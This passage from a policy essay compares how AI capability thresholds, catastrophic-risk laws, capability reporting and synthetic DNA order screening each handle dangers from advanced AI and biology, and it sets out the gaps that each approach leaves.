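A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer intended. The developer defines a dangerous ability, tests the model for it, and adds safeguards if the model appears to have it or the results are too uncertain to tell.

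OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones. Severe harm means roughly thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without human help.

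Testing for these abilities is difficult because no one can responsibly ask a novice to make a weapon and see whether the model helps. Developers instead use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems, attempts by specialists to obtain harmful answers, and trials that compare people with and without the model. A model's high score on written questions does not prove that a novice using it could do the laboratory work, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. A low score is not fully reassuring either, because a tester with better tools might get better results from the same model.

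The developer then has to decide on incomplete evidence. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and run programs for its users. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology as a precaution. Under a precautionary approach, the developer treats a model as above the threshold unless it has good reason to believe otherwise, so more models will be classified that way than if the developer needed proof of danger.

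Precaution does less harm here than when a funder reviews projects. A funder that wrongly refuses a grant stops the research, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT agent, with extra safeguards. A false alarm mostly affects the product's users. For example, the safeguards might block the answer to a student's harmless question about viruses.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for computer security. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release, because someone could steal a model or lose control of it inside the company. OpenAI released a version of Astra to the public that refuses advanced requests about attacking computers, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities.

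Restricted access suits a dual-use ability, because the skill that lets an attacker find a flaw in software also lets an engineer find and fix it. A company can help the engineer and refuse the attacker if it can tell them apart. A large bank will be easier to vet than a small hospital with one overworked computer technician, though the hospital may need the help more. Restrictions also work only if the company keeps the model's weights private.

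Anthropic has its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help for more capable groups that want to make novel ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model could help such a group make a known weapon but not a novel one. Still, someone had to decide how much help is significant and how different a weapon must be to count as novel. These terms are about as vague as "substantial risk" in the biology policy, though evaluators can test the model again.

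The developer makes these judgements and also loses money if it delays a release. Outsiders can check some of the work. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI's latest safety competition offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards. The competition is a useful test of the safeguards, but it cannot show whether OpenAI set the threshold correctly or missed another dangerous ability.

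### The dangers each framework covers

Rules for powerful models focus on a few dangers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few specified behaviours, such as expert-level help with a weapon or escape from human control. Unlike the biology policies, the law sets numerical thresholds for harm, but it lets developers set their own capability thresholds.

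New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on extreme harm from the most powerful models. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, partly based on a compute threshold. Companies that sign the chapter must assess four named risks and look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

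The Congressional Research Service describes two further documents from 2026. In May, OpenAI published a governance framework that covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic proposed a framework for governments under which developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. The proposal also covers preparing society for biological and cyber threats.

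| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | As a subject for further study | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Biological | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
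| EU code of practice, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| California's law, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |

Every row includes weapons, cyberattacks and some concern about control. None lists unfair hiring, surveillance or ordinary fraud separately, though the EU code's wider duty might cover some of these if they were serious enough.

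### Severity as a filter

A fair objection is that these frameworks make AI's dangers easier to list by leaving most of them out. Small harms can add up. If faulty hiring software processed 10 million applications a year, wrongly rejected 1% of them, and cost each rejected applicant $10,000 in lost pay, the total loss would be $1 billion a year. California's law would not count this loss, because lost pay is not property damage, the losses do not come from a single incident, and unfair hiring is not one of the specified behaviours.

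Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do in 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, as the harm from a pandemic would be. Biased hiring would probably not meet the last two conditions, because employers discriminated against people long before 2021 and a court can order an employer to compensate a rejected applicant.

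A strict filter also leaves testers more time for the few models that might help someone make a weapon. Nearly every language model can rank job applicants unfairly or write a misleading letter. If either ability were enough to require the strongest safeguards, testers would have to treat nearly every model as dangerous.

This is a good argument for keeping the most serious dangers in a category of their own, especially when crossing the threshold can delay a model's release or keep it from most of the public. It doesn't follow that the other harms need no rules. The EU's list of high-risk uses should cover many of them from December 2027. An American job applicant has to rely mostly on discrimination law and a few state rules, and may not find out that software made the decision.

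Manipulation is hard to classify either way. It could severely damage a democracy, but the damage might build up over years without any single incident. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its 2025 framework, saying it would address the risk through rules on how people use its products. Its May 2026 document then included harmful manipulation as one of four dangers. The EU code names the same four, and European rules probably influenced OpenAI's list.

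Listing manipulation does not make it easy to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect on opinions that had mostly faded months later, so a developer would have to decide when to measure persuasion as well as how much is too much.

### Reporting a capability before release

A dangerous ability in a new model may be useful to the people who defend against it, if they learn about it in time. A June 2024 proposal for coordinated reporting of dual-use capabilities would create a US government office to receive reports from developers and independent researchers and pass the important ones to the agencies best able to respond. The proposal follows a practice in computer security, where researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before criminals learn of it.

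For example, a developer might discover before release that its model can find serious flaws in the software that runs power stations. Under the proposal, the developer would tell the reporting office, which would alert the agency responsible for energy security. The agency and the developer could then use the same model to find and repair the flaws. The government could also track improvements in a publicly available biological design tool and develop countermeasures over time.

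The proposal takes its definition of a dual-use capability from the 2023 executive order. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought current definitions were too vague. Under vague definitions, some companies might report everything because they fear penalties for not reporting, while others might report nothing because they are unsure of their legal protection. The proposal assumes that testing methods exist and will improve, and does not try to solve the problem of testing.

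A vague category does less damage in a reporting system than in a ban, because a mistaken report initially just wastes some time. But an office that received a thousand reports for every serious one would soon struggle to find the serious ones, much as a funder would struggle to find 20 dangerous projects among 100,000.

California law now requires part of this. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But an incident report usually comes after something has gone wrong, and the 2024 proposal was meant to warn defenders beforehand.

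### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Making a virus from a digital design requires physical DNA or RNA. A biologist can send a sequence to a specialist supplier, which builds the molecule and ships it. The lawyer Ram (2026) describes these suppliers as the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his own carry out the check. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This resembles the old procedure for pathogen research, in which a list determined which cases needed human judgement. But the supplier has an exact sequence to examine and can often resolve a false alarm by contacting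 the customer.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA can screen orders without a definition of dual-use AI research. A dangerous sequence is equally dangerous whether a biological model designed it, a chatbot helped to adapt it or a scientist worked it out by hand. The supplier doesn't need to know how much computing anyone used or whether an AI agent connected two harmless programs. Screening therefore avoids much of the argument from breadth, at least for dangers that require synthetic DNA or RNA.

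Suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily after scientists used such DNA to make poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how suppliers adopted screening software in the mid-2000s and formed groups to share it. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order then led to a requirement that scientists with federal life-sciences funding buy only from suppliers that screened their orders.

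Gammack calls the voluntary system useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and sometimes means turning away a customer, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. A few careless suppliers can also undermine the careful ones, because a customer refused by one company can try another. Project review does not have this problem, since one university's poor review of its own research does not weaken another's reviews.

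### From resemblance to function

The government's 2024 screening framework originally identified sequences of concern by their resemblance to regulated organisms. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, suppliers had to look for stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, that matched a regulated pathogen or toxin better than anything else. They could exempt some genes with no plausible connection to disease, because dangerous bacteria need many of the same basic genes as harmless ones.

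From 13 October 2026, the framework called for checks on stretches of only 50 nucleotides and for ways to recognise orders that customers had split up. Suppliers were also supposed to "make efforts" to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism. Ram describes the change as a shift from resemblance to function. That is the right direction, but "make efforts" is much weaker than requiring suppliers to catch every sequence with a dangerous function.

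The change has a similar rationale to dropping the list of 15 biological agents and toxins. AI tools may change a protein's sequence while preserving its function, so that it no longer resembles anything on a list. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in 2025 that some AI-redesigned sequences could evade screening software in computer tests, though they did not show that the designs were dangerous, and screening companies had issued fixes before publication.

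Screening by function has the same drawback as judging research by its outcome, because suppliers may disagree about what an unfamiliar sequence does. The framework suggested considering the scientific evidence that a sequence contributes to disease, how widely its function is known and how easily someone could misuse it, but people could reasonably weigh these criteria differently. Ram noted on 2 October that the government had promised guidance before the deadline but had not issued it.

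It was also unclear whether the deadline still had legal force. Epstein and colleagues say that the May 2025 executive order overrode the funding requirement and left the future of screening uncertain. According to the Johns Hopkins page, the order did not explicitly rescind the framework, and an official notice in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says only that agencies will revise or replace it. The White House ended the uncertainty by issuing a replacement 23 days after the new standard was due to begin.

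### The national policy of November 2026

The *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, issued on 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework required suppliers to keep records for three years and let them certify themselves.

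NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm for identifying sequences of concern, and test whether suppliers and screening systems can be fooled. Giving this work to one body should make decisions more consistent than letting each supplier choose its own method. It also makes the category easier to update, because NIST can revise the list without asking every university to learn a new definition.

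The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA instead of ordering it. New machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, with the full policy in force in October 2027. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Science*. NTI notes that NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding.

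The largest gap is the private market. A company, laboratory or individual without federal life-sciences money can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Under the policy, officials should encourage screening for all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for enforcing this. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, because one procedure is simpler than two, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

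Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but criticises its exclusion of private buyers and its 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require this. She also notes that people can alter an organism's DNA without having DNA made from scratch.

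New methods may widen some of these gaps. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call the policy a big step forward but say that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They also want controls on commercial laboratories and materials such as live pathogens. They write for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, and their goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if suppliers met these goals, some would let dangerous orders through.

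Foreign suppliers are another difficulty. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. American rules may influence some of them, because a foreign company will need certification to sell to federally funded scientists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks requirements for access to the US market may spread screening through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. Suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive.

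Congress could close the domestic gap. NTI wants legislators to combine two pending bills into one that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in a letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support is welcome but not very surprising, since the duties would fall mainly on other businesses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy likewise places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers.

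Even perfect screening would stop only harms that depend on synthetic DNA or RNA. The nerve agent VX, which Urbina and colleagues' software rediscovered, is a small molecule that contains neither, so controlling it requires checks on chemicals. Persuasive chatbots and hiring software can cause harm without any specialized material, so there is no supplier who could examine an order and refuse to fill it.

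### The approaches beside project review

The table's project review column covers the US biology policy of July 2026. Mondaq summarises that policy's reviewers and penalties. The other columns cover the EU's Annex III, the company thresholds and the November policy on DNA orders.

| | Project review | Uses | Capabilities | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research that could produce a dangerous outcome | A system whose intended purpose is on the list | A model that has, or may have, a defined dangerous ability | An order for synthetic DNA or RNA, or for a machine that makes them |
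| Who decides | The scientist, the institution, a national board and the funder | The provider, then regulators | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The supplier, using a screening system verified by NIST |
| When it applies | Before and during the research | When someone sells or adopts a system for that use | Mostly after training and before release | Before the customer receives the material |
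| What follows | Changes to the project, or refusal of funding | Risk controls, records and human oversight | Safeguards, restricted access or delay | A check on the customer, then delivery, refusal or a report to the authorities |
| Main harms missed | Dangers that nobody foresees, and work outside federal funding | Hidden or unlisted uses, including weapons design | Widespread smaller harms, abilities that tests miss, and models whose developers do not test them | Persuasion, unfair hiring, cyberattacks and other harms that need no synthetic DNA, as well as orders outside the rules |
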